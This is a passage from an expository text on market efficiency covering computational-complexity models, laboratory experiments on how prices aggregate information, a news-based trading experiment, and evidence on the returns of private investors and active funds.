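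Grossman and Stiglitz reached a similar conclusion with their own model, in which trade shrank toward zero as they removed the noise. Without any noise, the outcome depends on whether traders have to pay for their information. Milgrom and Stokey's traders get theirs free, so the price can reveal all of it even though nobody profits. Grossman and Stiglitz's traders would have to buy theirs, and they wouldn't do so if they could learn the same information from the price for free.

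So private information can be profitable only if some people trade for other reasons, or if one of Milgrom and Stokey's other conditions fails. The condition that traders agree about how to interpret information is especially doubtful. They can start with different opinions about the harvest, but they must agree about how likely each survey result is given a good harvest and given a poor one. If they disagree about that, even a published survey can give them a reason to trade.

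## Models in which traders have the same data but different computing power

Milgrom and Stokey assumed that traders agree about how to interpret information. One reason they might disagree is that working out what the data imply takes computation, and some traders can do more of it than others. Timmermann and Granger allowed for this by including forecasting models and search methods in their definition of efficiency. Computer scientists have since made the idea precise by limiting what each trader can compute.

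Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, call a market efficient with respect to given resources, such as an amount of time or memory, if no strategy that uses only those resources can make a profit. By this definition, a market can be efficient for a day trader and inefficient for a hedge fund with more computers, even if both see the same prices.

### A pattern that takes two days' memory

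Hasanhodzic and colleagues defined a trader's memory as the number of past price moves her strategy can use. In their model, she gains 1 for correctly predicting the direction of the next move and loses 1 for a wrong prediction. They proved that for any length of memory, there is a market that is efficient for traders with that memory but not for traders who remember one more move.

The smallest case is a market with a three-day cycle. On each of the first two days, the price moves up or down by 1 at random. The third day's move is the product of the first two, so the price rises if they were in the same direction and falls if they weren't. Then a new cycle starts with two new random moves. Each of these four cycles is equally likely:

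| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

A trader who remembers one day gains nothing on average. Whether the price rose or fell on day 2, it will rise on day 3 in one of the two possible cycles and fall in the other. The moves on days 1 and 2 are random, so knowing the previous day's move doesn't help her predict them either.

A trader who remembers two days can predict the next move by multiplying the last two. Her prediction is always right on day 3 but no better than a coin flip on days 1 and 2. She can't skip those days, because she can't tell from two moves where she is in the cycle. She is therefore right (1 + ½ + ½) / 3 = two-thirds of the time, and gains 1 per cycle on average.

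Both traders have access to the same price record. The first fails only because her strategy can't use the move from the day before yesterday. A common statistical test, which looks for correlations between moves one day apart, two days apart and so on, would also fail, however much data it used. Any two moves in this market are independent, and the pattern appears only when someone considers three moves together.

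Longer cycles work the same way. If ten random moves come before the product, nobody who remembers nine moves or fewer can profit. A trader who remembers ten predicts one day in eleven with certainty and guesses the others correctly half the time, for an accuracy of about 55%.

### How simple traders can create profits for sophisticated ones

Hasanhodzic and colleagues then let trading change the prices. A strategy's trades shrink a price move by 1 when it predicts the direction correctly and enlarge the move by 1 when it predicts the wrong direction. The next trader faces the altered market. Since even the best strategy for a given memory makes mistakes, some moves can grow with each round until they look like a bubble. In one of their examples, the best strategy with a memory of two moves produced a bubble, while the best strategy with a memory of three did not.

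They also proved that a trader with a long memory can do better when a trader with a short memory is also in the market. Their example is a long cycle in two halves. Each half contains a predictable move of size 30 and ends with a small move. To predict the small move, a trader has to combine the direction of the move of 30 with the directions of the moves after it, but the rule in the second half is the reverse of the rule in the first. The long-memory trader can see that there was a move of 30 but can't tell which half she is in, so she predicts only the two moves of 30 and gains 2 per cycle.

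The short-memory trader can predict only the first move of 30. If he trades before the long-memory trader, he reduces that move to 29. She can then tell the two halves of the cycle apart, because only the first contains a 29, and she gains 4 per cycle by applying the right rule in each half. If another long-memory trader had gone first, both moves would have shrunk to 29, the halves would still look alike, and she would gain only 2.

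Hasanhodzic and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the technological arms race among quantitative trading firms. Their example proves that the effect is possible, but they built the cycle to produce it, so the proof doesn't show how often the effect happens in real markets. The model also counts only correct predictions of direction, so a move of 29 counts the same as a move of 30. It also assumes that traders act one after another. Hasanhodzic and colleagues defend this by pointing out that some popular strategies change only once a month, which leaves faster traders time to act in between.

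### Maymin's claim about P and NP

A trader who remembers all the data may still lack the time to search it. Maymin (2009), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, tied market efficiency to whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so their solutions are quick to check but slow to find. Maymin argued that profitable trading strategies are also quick to check but slow to find, because anyone can quickly test a given strategy on past prices, but there are far too many strategies to test them all.

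Maymin considered strategies that look at the last few moves of a price and then either buy or stay out. Ten moves up or down can form 1,024 patterns, and a strategy has to specify what to do after each, so there are 2^1,024 strategies, a number with 309 digits. For a single asset, however, an investor can take each pattern separately, add up the returns that followed it in the past, and buy after that pattern if the total is positive. Maymin accepted that this finds the best strategy in polynomial time, so a market with one asset could be efficient even if P and NP differ.

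Choosing among several assets on a limited budget is the hard part. Suppose an investor has $100 and can choose from three trades, which cost $60, $50 and $50 and should earn $7, $5 and $5. The first trade has the best return per dollar, but it leaves too little money for either of the others. She does better to skip it and earn $10 from the other two. With 50 possible trades, there are about a million billion combinations. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. It is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Maymin concluded that if P = NP, investors can find all the patterns and trade them away. If P and NP differ, he concluded, investors will eventually be unable to complete the search as price records get longer, and they will miss profitable patterns.

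To prove the other direction, Maymin proposed using an efficient market as a computer. Consider a logic puzzle that asks whether a, b, c and d can be set to true or false so that "a or b or not c" and "a or not b or d" both hold. Large puzzles of this kind are NP-complete. An investor could let each letter stand for a share and turn the first condition into a bundle of orders to buy A, buy B or sell C, in which filling one order cancels the other two. The second condition becomes a bundle to buy A, sell B or buy D. Maymin reasoned that if there is a profitable way to fill every bundle, traders in an efficient market will find it and so solve the puzzle. Exchanges did not offer such orders across different shares when he wrote.

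This is the weaker direction of the proof. As Maymin describes the scheme, one trader could complete the first bundle by selling share A to the investor, while another completed a different bundle by buying share A from him. Every bundle would then be complete even if the puzzle had no solution. The argument's standard of efficiency is also too strict, because by Jensen's definition a profit that costs more to find than it pays is not an inefficiency. Maymin replied that graduate students and hobbyists search without pay because they enjoy it or learn from it. But their time and computers are limited, so they couldn't finish an impossibly long search either.

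Maymin offered one piece of evidence, from momentum strategies, in which traders buy the shares that did best over the previous few months and sell those that did worst. In figures from earlier research, the average return was −6.56% in 1927–1940, 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989. Over the same years, the standard American database grew from about 125,000 monthly observations of shares to about 1.75 million, so the strategy did better as the data grew. But three periods are too few to separate the effect of more data from everything else that changed between the Depression and the 1980s. Momentum is also one of the simplest trading rules, so if investors overlooked it for decades, the difficulty of searching 2^1,024 strategies doesn't explain why.

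### Ranking markets by the machines that can beat them

In *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Edward Weinberger replaces the single question of whether a market is efficient with four. For each of four classes of computing machine, he asks whether any machine in the class could keep increasing its wealth without limit by betting on the available information:

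- a finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory however long the data are;
- a pushdown automaton, which can also keep a stack of notes of any height but can read only the top one;
- a linear bounded automaton, whose memory is limited to a fixed multiple of the length of the data;
- a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory.

If no Turing machine can beat a market, none of the weaker machines can either, but a stronger machine can sometimes predict a market that the weaker ones can't beat. Weinberger's clearest example is the series 123456789101112…, formed by writing out the whole numbers in order. In the long run each digit appears a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth, and so on, just as in a random series. A gambler with a fixed amount of memory therefore can't make her wealth grow at a steady rate by betting on the next digit, but a Turing machine can predict every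 digit by counting.

He also constructs a series that defeats every pushdown gambler. He lists all of these gamblers and gives each one a smaller stake than the one before. At each step, he works out how much the gamblers would have in total after each possible next symbol, and chooses the symbol that leaves them with the least. Their bets are at fair odds, so at least one symbol doesn't increase the total, and their combined wealth stays limited forever. Yet anyone with enough computing power to repeat the calculation knows every symbol in advance.

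Weinberger thinks real markets sometimes fail even the lowest test, because traders still make money from simple rules that a finite-state machine could follow. He also argues that such machines are too weak to describe markets fully. The sizes of price moves stay correlated over long periods, and the correlation fades more slowly than any finite-state model allows. However, Fama's evidence on daily price changes showed that a trader who can predict the size of a move can't necessarily predict its direction.

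Weinberger makes two objections to Maymin's argument. The first is that a trader has no profit until she closes her position, so besides finding a good moment to buy, she has to know whether the market will later reach a state in which she can sell at a gain. The second is that this depends on the order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, which Maymin left out of his search problem.

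Weinberger argues that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the order book is included. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most experts believe they are harder than NP-complete ones. His proof treats the order book for each share as a counter. A new offer to sell one share adds 1 to the counter, and a purchase takes 1 away. If a broker's system can choose its next order based on the price at which the last one went through, it can test whether a counter has reached zero. Counters with such a test can carry out any computation, so predicting whether a certain order will ever go through can be as hard as predicting what an arbitrary computer program will do. When the number and size of orders are limited, the question is PSPACE-complete.

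Maymin and Weinberger both rely on the difficulty of computation, but they describe the result in opposite ways. Maymin infers that markets are probably inefficient, because there must be patterns that nobody has found. Weinberger infers that markets are efficient in practice for most participants, who can't do the computation needed to profit, with the Medallion fund as an exception. Specifying the observer resolves most of the disagreement. A price that contains a pattern too hard for any actual trader to find is efficient relative to all of them but inefficient relative to a hypothetical trader with unlimited computing power.

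### What worst-case results leave open

A proof that a problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete concerns its hardest cases, so the cases traders meet may still be easy. For example, if prices are whole dollars, a standard method solves the knapsack problem in a number of steps roughly equal to the number of possible trades times the budget in dollars. With 1,000 trades and a budget of $1 million, it needs about a billion steps, which take an ordinary computer seconds. Other methods quickly find a choice that is guaranteed to be close to the best.

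Maymin knew that approximations often work well, but he argued that they matter less in finance because even if 99% of strategies are worthless, someone can get rich from the rest. But an investor can profit from a strategy that is better than the price, even if it isn't the best possible one. And if a search misses some profitable strategies, we can't infer from this how many there are or how much they would earn.

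Weinberger's theorem also has limited bearing on actual trading. It is about whether orders go through, not whether any strategy makes money. It depends on chains of conditional orders, which brokers' systems can handle but most exchanges don't. Someone could arrange such orders so that predicting whether they go through meant solving an extremely hard problem, but traders don't normally place orders for that purpose.

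In practice, the advantage may come from doing an easy calculation sooner. Weinberger worked at HSBC in 1992, when one trader there had the full-time job of looking for cases where exchanging dollars for yen and then yen for another currency gave a better rate than exchanging dollars for that currency directly. The arithmetic is trivial, but some months later the bank moved the trader to other work because its systems had become too slow to catch the opportunities regularly.

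### Prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked whether someone could set prices that a whole class of traders can't beat. In their imaginary market, traders buy and sell shares that each pay $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true and nothing if it is false. The traders all start from the same axioms, so they differ only in how much they can work out. A slow, reliable process publishes proofs day by day, and good prices should reflect what it will prove before the proofs appear.

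A trader exploits this market if the possible value of her holdings grows without limit while her possible losses stay limited. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader who works in polynomial time can exploit them. On day n, such a trader can take a number of steps up to some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion, and they gave a method:

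1. List every polynomial-time trader, by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit. A program that runs over its limit makes no trade that day.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any trade that could lose more than what is left of it.
3. Combine the traders into one firm, in which each successive trader on the list controls a smaller share of the money.
4. Each day, have a market maker work out how the firm would respond to any set of prices, and choose prices at which it can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

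The market maker can limit the firm's profits because the traders' orders have to change smoothly as prices change. If the firm wants to buy shares in a statement, he can raise the price until the firm stops buying or the price reaches $1, where a buyer can't profit. He holds the firm's gain to at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, 12.5 cents on the third and so on, so it never makes more than $1 in total. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, her small part of the firm would make unlimited profits too. The budgets limit the other traders' combined losses to $2, so the firm's profits would also be unlimited. Since the firm can't make more than $1, no trader on the list can exploit the prices.

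These prices are efficient relative to polynomial-time traders in the long run, but the theorem doesn't rule out profits for traders with more computing power. Suppose that on day n people trade shares that pay $1 if the digit of π at position 2ⁿ is a 7. By day 100, the position is a 31-digit number. If nobody can predict such distant digits in polynomial time, the price should settle near 10 cents, because about a tenth of the digits of π seem to be 7s. A trader with enough computing power to calculate the digits could buy at 10 cents whenever the digit is a 7 and sell whenever it isn't. She would make 90 cents a tenth of the time and 10 cents otherwise, an average of 18 cents per share, using no information that the others lack.

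The proof that the prices are "unexploitable" rules out unlimited profits but allows very large ones. For the 20th trader on the list with a budget of $1, it excludes only gains above about $6.3 million. Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that no program can calculate in advance how long the price of a provable statement will take to get close to $1. They call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

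An abridged version by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, adds that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A market maker could use the same method against more powerful traders, as long as he could list them all. But he would have to work out what every trader on his list would do, which takes more computing power than any of them has, and nobody in a real stock market can do that.

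### Patterns that investors could not have learned in time

More computing power helps traders only if the data contain enough evidence to make a prediction. Maymin assumed that investors look for longer patterns as the price record grows, for example patterns a twentieth as long as the record. With 1,000 days of prices, the patterns would be 50 moves long. About a million billion such patterns are possible, but the record contains only 951 overlapping stretches of that length. Almost every pattern that appears will therefore appear only once, and one case isn't enough to show what usually happens next, however powerful the computer.

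Ian Martin and Stefan Nagel studied a similar limit in *Market Efficiency in the Age of Big Data* (2022). In their model, companies' profits depend on many characteristics that everyone can observe, but investors don't know how much each characteristic matters. They learn this from past profits as well as anyone could and set share prices accordingly. They are indifferent to risk, so prices include no reward for bearing it.

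How much investors can learn depends on how many characteristics each company has. Suppose investors use one year's profits from 1,000 companies and estimate the effects by ordinary regression. With 10 characteristics, the average variance of the error in their forecasts is 1% of the random variation in profits, and with 500 it is 50%. Martin and Nagel's investors use a better method, which starts from sensible beliefs about how large the effects are likely to be, but they still make substantial errors when there are about as many characteristics as companies.

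These errors affect many companies in the same way. If investors underestimated how much patents add to profits, the shares of companies with many patents will have done better than expected. A researcher who studies the returns later will find that patents "predicted" them. At the time, though, investors could not have known whether their estimate was too low or too high. Martin and Nagel showed that standard tests, which look for patterns in the same returns they then try to explain, will very often reject market efficiency in this model, even though investors made the best possible use of their information.

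Franzoni's example of unusually high dividends showed how hindsight can mislead a researcher about one company over time. Martin and Nagel's result is more troubling for research that compares thousands of companies, because investors can misjudge each additional characteristic, leaving another error for the researcher to discover. The researcher has the advantage of later data, as does a forecasting system with look-ahead bias when it is tested on past events.

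The remedy is to choose a trading rule using only data up to some date and then see what it earns afterwards. In Martin and Nagel's model such a rule earns nothing on average, because investors have already learned everything they could from the earlier data. If a rule chosen this way earns a profit in a real market, and neither risk nor trading costs explain it, the researcher has evidence that investors overlooked something they could have known.

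## Experiments in which the researcher controls who knows what

A model specifies both what traders know and how they reason. In a laboratory market, the researcher still decides what each participant knows, but real people do the reasoning and keep the money they make. The researcher also decides what the asset will pay, so the actual price can be compared with a correct one. Trading records from real markets show neither what each trader knew nor what the correct price was. Fama wrote in 1991 that market efficiency "per se is not testable", but Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) reply in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* that laboratory markets make it testable. The joint hypothesis problem also matters less in these markets, because the asset pays out within minutes and the sums are small.

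### When some traders know the payout

*Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information* (Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, 1982) describes markets for a security whose payout depended on a random draw. Before trading opened, Plott and Sunder told some participants the result. The others didn't know who these insiders were. After some repetition, prices moved almost immediately to about the level they would have had if everyone had known the payout, and the insiders earned virtually the same as everyone else.

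Plott and Sunder's insiders earned almost nothing extra from their information. Kyle's insider does profit from knowing the exact value, probably because she has no rivals and can hide among noise traders. Plott and Sunder's insiders had to compete with one another, and the experimenters added nobody who traded at random. When insiders bid for a security that would pay well, the price rose, and the other participants could learn from the rise. The insiders also got their information free. By Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, if they had been charged for it, they would not have kept buying it.

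In *Price-Conveyed Information vs. Observed Insider Behavior*, Banks questioned how the uninformed traders had learned. The same people were insiders throughout each market, so the others might have learned to recognise and copy them instead of reading the price. Traders on a stock exchange can't do this when trading is anonymous.

Informed traders also seem to make prices more accurate in markets for assets that last several periods. According to *Informational Asymmetries in Laboratory Asset Markets with State-Dependent Fundamentals*, prices strayed further from true values when no trader was informed than when some traders had better information than others.

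### When each trader knows part of the answer

Participants have a harder task when no one participant knows the payout but they could work it out by pooling their information, as with the two secret coin flips. Plott and Sunder (1983) studied this case in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, published in final form in 1988. They ran eleven markets, each with eight or twelve students from the University of Chicago, the California Institute of Technology or the Indian Institute of Management.

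Suppose a security will pay 50, 240 or 490 francs (the laboratory's own currency) with equal chances, and the true payout is 50. The experimenters tell half the participants that it isn't 240 and the other half that it isn't 490. The first group values the security at 270, the average of 50 and 490, and the second values it at 145, the average of 50 and 240. If people use only their own clues, the first group will bid the price up to 270. That price is efficient relative to the first group's information, but anyone who had seen both clues would know it was 220 francs too high.

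Corgnet and colleagues explain how participants could, in principle, work out the payout from the price. If the payout weren't 50, half the participants would have a clue ruling out 50. They would value the security at 365, the average of 240 and 490, and would be willing to pay more than 270. If nobody is willing to pay that much, nobody has that clue, so the payout must be 50 and the price should fall to 50.

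In three of the markets, the security paid everyone the same amount, and prices became accurate. Plott and Sunder measured this in the last round in which each payout occurred. In one market, average prices in those rounds were 50, 240 and 489 francs, against true values of 50, 240 and 490. Another market needed about eleven rounds to get close. By the end, participants' profits were also close to what they would have been if everyone had known the payout.

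Six markets used a single security that paid different amounts to different people. For the same draw, one participant might receive 230 francs and another only 70, and nobody knew what the others would get. These differences gave people a reason to trade, as differences in wealth or attitudes to risk do outside the laboratory. The correct price is the highest payout that anyone can collect, because whoever can collect it should outbid the rest. But prices stayed far from this level. In one market they drifted upwards and then remained about the same whatever the draw. Across the six markets and the later rounds of two others that switched to this design, participants achieved on average only 47% of the possible gains from trading. One explanation is that participants couldn't tell whether a high bidder had a favourable clue or was simply someone who received a large payout.

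Those two other markets had begun with a different design. People's payouts still varied, but there were three securities, one for each possible draw, and each paid out only if its draw came up. Prices were much more accurate with this design, and participants achieved about 90% of the possible gains.

The order of bids and offers suggests how the clues spread. Suppose the draw is X, Y or Z. Someone who knows that it isn't Y knows that the Y security is worthless to everybody, so she can safely offer to sell it. People who know that the draw isn't Z can infer from her offer that it is X, and start bidding for the X security. In 12 of 18 rounds, the first action was an offer to sell a worthless security by someone who knew it was worthless, compared with about four rounds expected by chance. In 15 of the 18, trading in the security that would pay out began with a bid.

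Plott and Sunder also checked whether someone who saw only prices could have made money in the markets where the clues were not combined. They compared four mechanical rules that traded on price trends with buying at the start of a round and holding. Each rule did worse than buying and holding at least as often as it did better. A market can therefore largely pass a weak-form test of this kind even when its prices are far from the truth. But buying and holding would have made money on average in all eight of these markets, so the prices were not completely unpredictable.

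### A replication that failed and a design that worked

Plott and Sunder claimed only that markets can combine scattered information, but later economists often cited their work as showing that markets actually do so. Corgnet and colleagues preregistered their plan and reran the two designs that had worked. They ran four sessions of each of the five original markets with 144 undergraduates at Chapman University.

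The replication did not reproduce Plott and Sunder's result. Overall, prices were slightly further from the true values than from the prices people would pay if they used only their own clues. Prices were no more accurate in sessions where everyone had already taken part in an earlier market. Corgnet and colleagues calculated that someone who initially gave the original claim a 50% chance of being true should have raised this to about 95% after Plott and Sunder's results, then cut it to 0.2% after the replication. However, the calculation covers only two possibilities, no effect or one as large as the original results implied, so markets might still combine information weakly.

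Corgnet and colleagues then tried a new design that combined two features Plott and Sunder had tested separately, the same payout for everyone and a separate security for each outcome. In the final rounds of all eight sessions, prices were closer to the true values than to the prices people would pay if they used only their own clues. Participants needed practice to reach these prices. In one market, a security that would pay 525 francs sold for an average of 230 in the first round and 510 in the twelfth. Some errors remained large, and in the worst session the final prices missed the true values by 108 francs on average.

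| Securities traded | Payout | Plott and Sunder | Corgnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Differs between people | Clues not combined | Not rerun |
| One | Same for everyone | Clues combined | Clues not combined |
| One for each outcome | Differs between people | Clues combined | Clues not combined |
| One for each outcome | Same for everyone | Not tried | Clues combined |

Participants' reasoning ability may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The economist Roy Radner warned in 1982 that learning scattered information from prices would take computing capacity "far beyond what is realistic". Plott and Sunder's students came from highly selective institutions and may have been unusually good at this kind of puzzle. But the new design succeeded with students from the same university as the failed replication, so ability can't be the only obstacle. The new design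 also requires less reasoning, because a low offer is easy to interpret when each outcome has its own security and everyone values it equally.

Prediction markets usually have both of these features, and Corgnet and colleagues cite several that have forecast well. An ordinary share has neither, because it is a single security whose value depends on every possible future for the company, and its owners differ in their taxes and attitudes to risk. In a later version of the paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet and colleagues concluded that markets should be expected to combine information only in limited circumstances.

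We can't assume that the failures apply to stock markets either. The replication's sessions lasted two to three and a half hours, and average earnings ranged from about $16 to $54, plus a participation fee. Traders who worked out how to read the prices couldn't raise more money to trade with, and traders who kept losing couldn't hire an analyst, so we can't tell from the experiments whether professionals would eventually have corrected the prices. The assets were also much simpler than shares. They had three possible payouts with known odds, and the experimenters announced the actual payout at the end of each round.

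### Trading on tomorrow's newspaper

Nassim Taleb, a writer and former trader, conjectured that an investor who received the news 24 hours early would go bust in less than a year. *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes how Victor Haghani, James White and colleagues at the investment firm Elm Wealth tested a version of this conjecture with real news and historical prices.

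In November 2023, the researchers gave $50 each to 118 young adults trained in finance, most of them graduate students. The participants had 45 minutes to trade using 15 front pages of the Wall Street Journal, one from each year between 2008 and 2022, with market prices blacked out. After reading a Wednesday front page, for example, they could bet on a rise or fall in American shares and in 30-year government bonds from Monday's close to Tuesday's. They could take positions of up to 50 times their money in each market and finish with anything from nothing to $100.

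On average, participants finished with $51.62, a gain of 3.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from breaking even. About 45% lost money, and 16% lost everything. They predicted the direction correctly in 51.5% of their 2,067 bets (48.2% for shares and 56.2% for bonds). All these bets were on the same 30 price movements, so even the result for bonds is weak evidence that they could tell from the news which way prices would move.

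Monday's prices were thus close to efficient relative to people who had Wednesday's newspaper, but extremely inefficient relative to six people who played an online version repeatedly until they knew every price movement. Those six got the maximum possible score, multiplying their starting money by 70,575.

The students' first problem was working out how the news would affect prices. Prices respond to the difference between the news and what traders expected, and a front page may contain little about those expectations. Several participants said they needed to know what traders had been worried about at the time. Elm Wealth accepts that advance news about individual companies might have been more useful. The technician in the drug example doesn't need this context, because the trial result determines what the share is worth.

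The second problem was the size of the bets. On about 30% of the days when they traded, participants took positions worth more than 20 times their money, so a 5% move against them would have wiped them out. They also didn't bet more on the days when they were more often right. To separate the two problems, Elm Wealth recalculated the results using the same predictions but fixed positions of 6 times a participant's money for shares and 8 times for bonds. These are roughly the sizes Kelly's rule gives for someone who expects to be right 55% of the time. Nobody would have gone bust, but the average gain would have been only 10% because the predictions were so poor.

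Elm Wealth also invited five successful professional traders to play. All five made money, finishing with an average of 2.3 times their starting money. They were right on about 63% of their bets, passed up about a third of the opportunities, and bet heavily on some of the others.

Elm Wealth attributes most of their advantage to how much they bet, but its own figures suggest that prediction mattered more. It describes a simple rule for reading the headlines that would have been right 58% of the time for shares and 64% for bonds. With positions sized as in the recalculation, this rule would have turned $50 into about $120, slightly more than the professionals' average result, while the students' predictions would have produced only $55. Elm Wealth proposed the rule after the experiment, so we can't infer that anyone would have chosen it in advance, but the calculation shows how much that accuracy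 is worth. Choosing when to bet heavily also takes some skill at prediction, because a trader has to know which headlines she understands.

The comparison with the professionals has other weaknesses. Only five took part, and they played without supervision. They may have remembered how markets reacted on some of these days, which would introduce look-ahead bias. The front pages could also contain clues to the price movements. Elm Wealth points out that journalists may call an employment report "weak" because bonds rose after it came out, and an experienced trader is more likely to notice such a clue.

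The small stakes make the students' bets hard to interpret. Someone who is careful with her savings may gamble with $50 that she has just been given. The limits on the payout also meant that students could lose no more than the original $50, so one who had no idea which way prices would move and cared only about her average payout had little to lose by making very large bets. About 1,500 people played the online version with no money at stake, and 36% of them went bust, more than twice the share among the students. The online players may also have had less training, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the money.

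## Trading records of ordinary investors and fund managers

Trading records don't show what people knew, but this matters least for private investors. Few of them have inside information, so their results are a fair test of whether prices are efficient relative to people who follow the news and pick shares.

### Private investors

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. After costs, the average household earned 16.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. The households that traded most earned only 11.4%. At these rates, $10,000 would have grown over six years to about $26,900 in the market and $19,100 for the households that traded most.

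This comparison understates how badly the households did, because they favoured small companies and "value" shares, which are cheap relative to a company's accounts, and a passive portfolio of similar shares would have beaten the market in those years. *The Lure of Trading?*, LeCompte's summary of the study, reports that after adjusting for these preferences, the average household trailed by 3.7% a year and the most active fifth by 10.3%. Because of the joint hypothesis problem, economists can argue about the size of the shortfall, but the most active households did badly with or without the adjustment.

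Trading costs were the main cause. The average household replaced about three-quarters of its portfolio every year. Before costs, households that traded a lot earned about as much as households that traded little, so their choice of shares was neither good nor especially bad. Barber and Odean attribute the amount of trading to overconfidence.

Prices were thus close to efficient relative to these households, but that doesn't show that the prices were correct. Suppose half of all shares were worth 20% more than their price and the other half 20% less, and private investors couldn't tell which were which. They would buy equal numbers of each, so they would earn about the market return before costs and less after costs, just as they would if every price were correct.

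Data from one broker also can't show who was on the other side of the trades. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used the complete trading history of every investor in the Taiwanese stock market from 1995 to 1999. After commissions and taxes, trading cost individual investors as a group 3.8 percentage points a year, and their losses equalled 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year.

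Before costs, one group's gain relative to the market is another group's loss. The institutions were ahead even after costs, so private investors must have been losing to them before costs as well. This suggests that prices were inefficient relative to the institutions, although part of the gain may have been payment for being ready to trade when others were in a hurry. Almost all of the private investors' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which accept a price already on offer instead of waiting for a better one.

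Barber and colleagues then looked for exceptions among day traders, who buy and sell the same share within a day. In *The cross-section of speculator skill*, they ranked Taiwanese day traders by their returns in one year and measured how they did in the next, for each year from 1992 to 2006. Traders who had only been lucky in the first year would not be expected to do well in the second.

The 500 best traders went on to earn 0.613% a day before fees and 0.379% after, or about $38 a day on $10,000. The lowest-ranked traders lost 0.115% a day before fees and 0.289% after. Fewer than 1% of day traders could predictably make money after fees. The market was clearly inefficient relative to these few, but an average over all day traders would have hidden them. As Fama noted about mutual funds, we can't tell from returns alone whether such traders have private information or better judgement.

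Traders at the bottom of the ranking who lose money before fees year after year are predicting worse than chance. Anyone who could identify their orders in time could have profited by doing the opposite, as long as the gain exceeded the fees. The same prices were therefore inefficient relative to an observer who knew who was trading, even if that observer knew nothing about the companies.

### Counting the funds that trail an index

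Professional fund managers have more time, data and training than private investors. The manager of an active fund picks investments to try to beat an index, while an index fund holds the shares that make up the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500 index of large American companies, regularly counts how many active funds perform worse than their index.

Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) found in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% over the whole of 2025. Fees explain only part of the shortfall, since 67% of the large-company accounts that managers ran for institutions trailed the index in 2025 even before fees, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*.

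The share of funds that trail their index over a short period is a poor measure of managers' skill. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard Mid-Year 2025* (2025) reports that 22% of funds investing in small American companies trailed their index in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, 69% did. Managers can't have become so much worse in a year. Many of these funds also hold some larger companies, which did better than small ones in early 2025 and worse in early 2026.

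Longer periods reduce this problem. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Morningstar for funds that buy shares in large, fast-growing American companies. Over ten years, 5% of the active funds survived and beat their passive benchmark. Over twenty years, fewer than 1% did, and 66% closed. Including the closed funds matters because a list of today's funds leaves out many of the failures.

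Even a count over many years leaves out the size of the gains and losses. A fund that trails the index by 0.1% counts the same as one that trails by 10%. A manager could therefore trail the index in most years and still beat it on average, just as someone who pays 10 for the usually worthless share can lose most of the time and still gain on average.

Another test is whether the same funds keep winning. S&P found that only 0.46% of the American share funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025 (ETF Trends, 2026). If funds had moved between quarters at random, 0.39% (¼ × ¼ × ¼ × ¼) would have been expected to do so. The winners therefore repeated their success about as often as they would have by luck.

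### Comparing funds with simulated luck

Among thousands of funds, some will have excellent long-term records by chance. If 3,000 managers each had a 50% chance of beating the market in any given year, about three would beat it ten years in a row. Researchers testing for skill therefore have to check whether there are more outstanding records than luck would produce.

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) compared each of 3,156 active American share funds with a passive portfolio that had a similar mix of small-company and value shares, using data from January 1984 to September 2006. Before fees, the money in active funds as a whole did about as well as the passive portfolios. After fees, it earned between 0.8% and 1% a year less.

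These totals can't show how much skill individual managers have. Before costs, the gains and losses of all active investors relative to the market have to cancel out. If every one of them became twice as good at analysing companies, the total would still be zero. Fama and French therefore looked at how widely the funds' results were spread, and compared the spread with what luck would produce:

1. They estimated each fund's abnormal return and subtracted it from the fund's return in every month. The adjusted fund had the same ups and downs as the real one but no skill beyond what it needed to match the benchmark.
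2. They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the record, so that some months came up repeatedly and others not at all. They used the same months for every fund, because funds tend to do well or badly together.
3. They recalculated each adjusted fund's abnormal return over the months drawn. Anything other than zero was luck. They divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how far luck typically moves it, and ranked the funds by this score.
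4. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the scores at each rank.

They did this separately for returns before and after fees. The simulated scores at the ranks below were the same in both cases.

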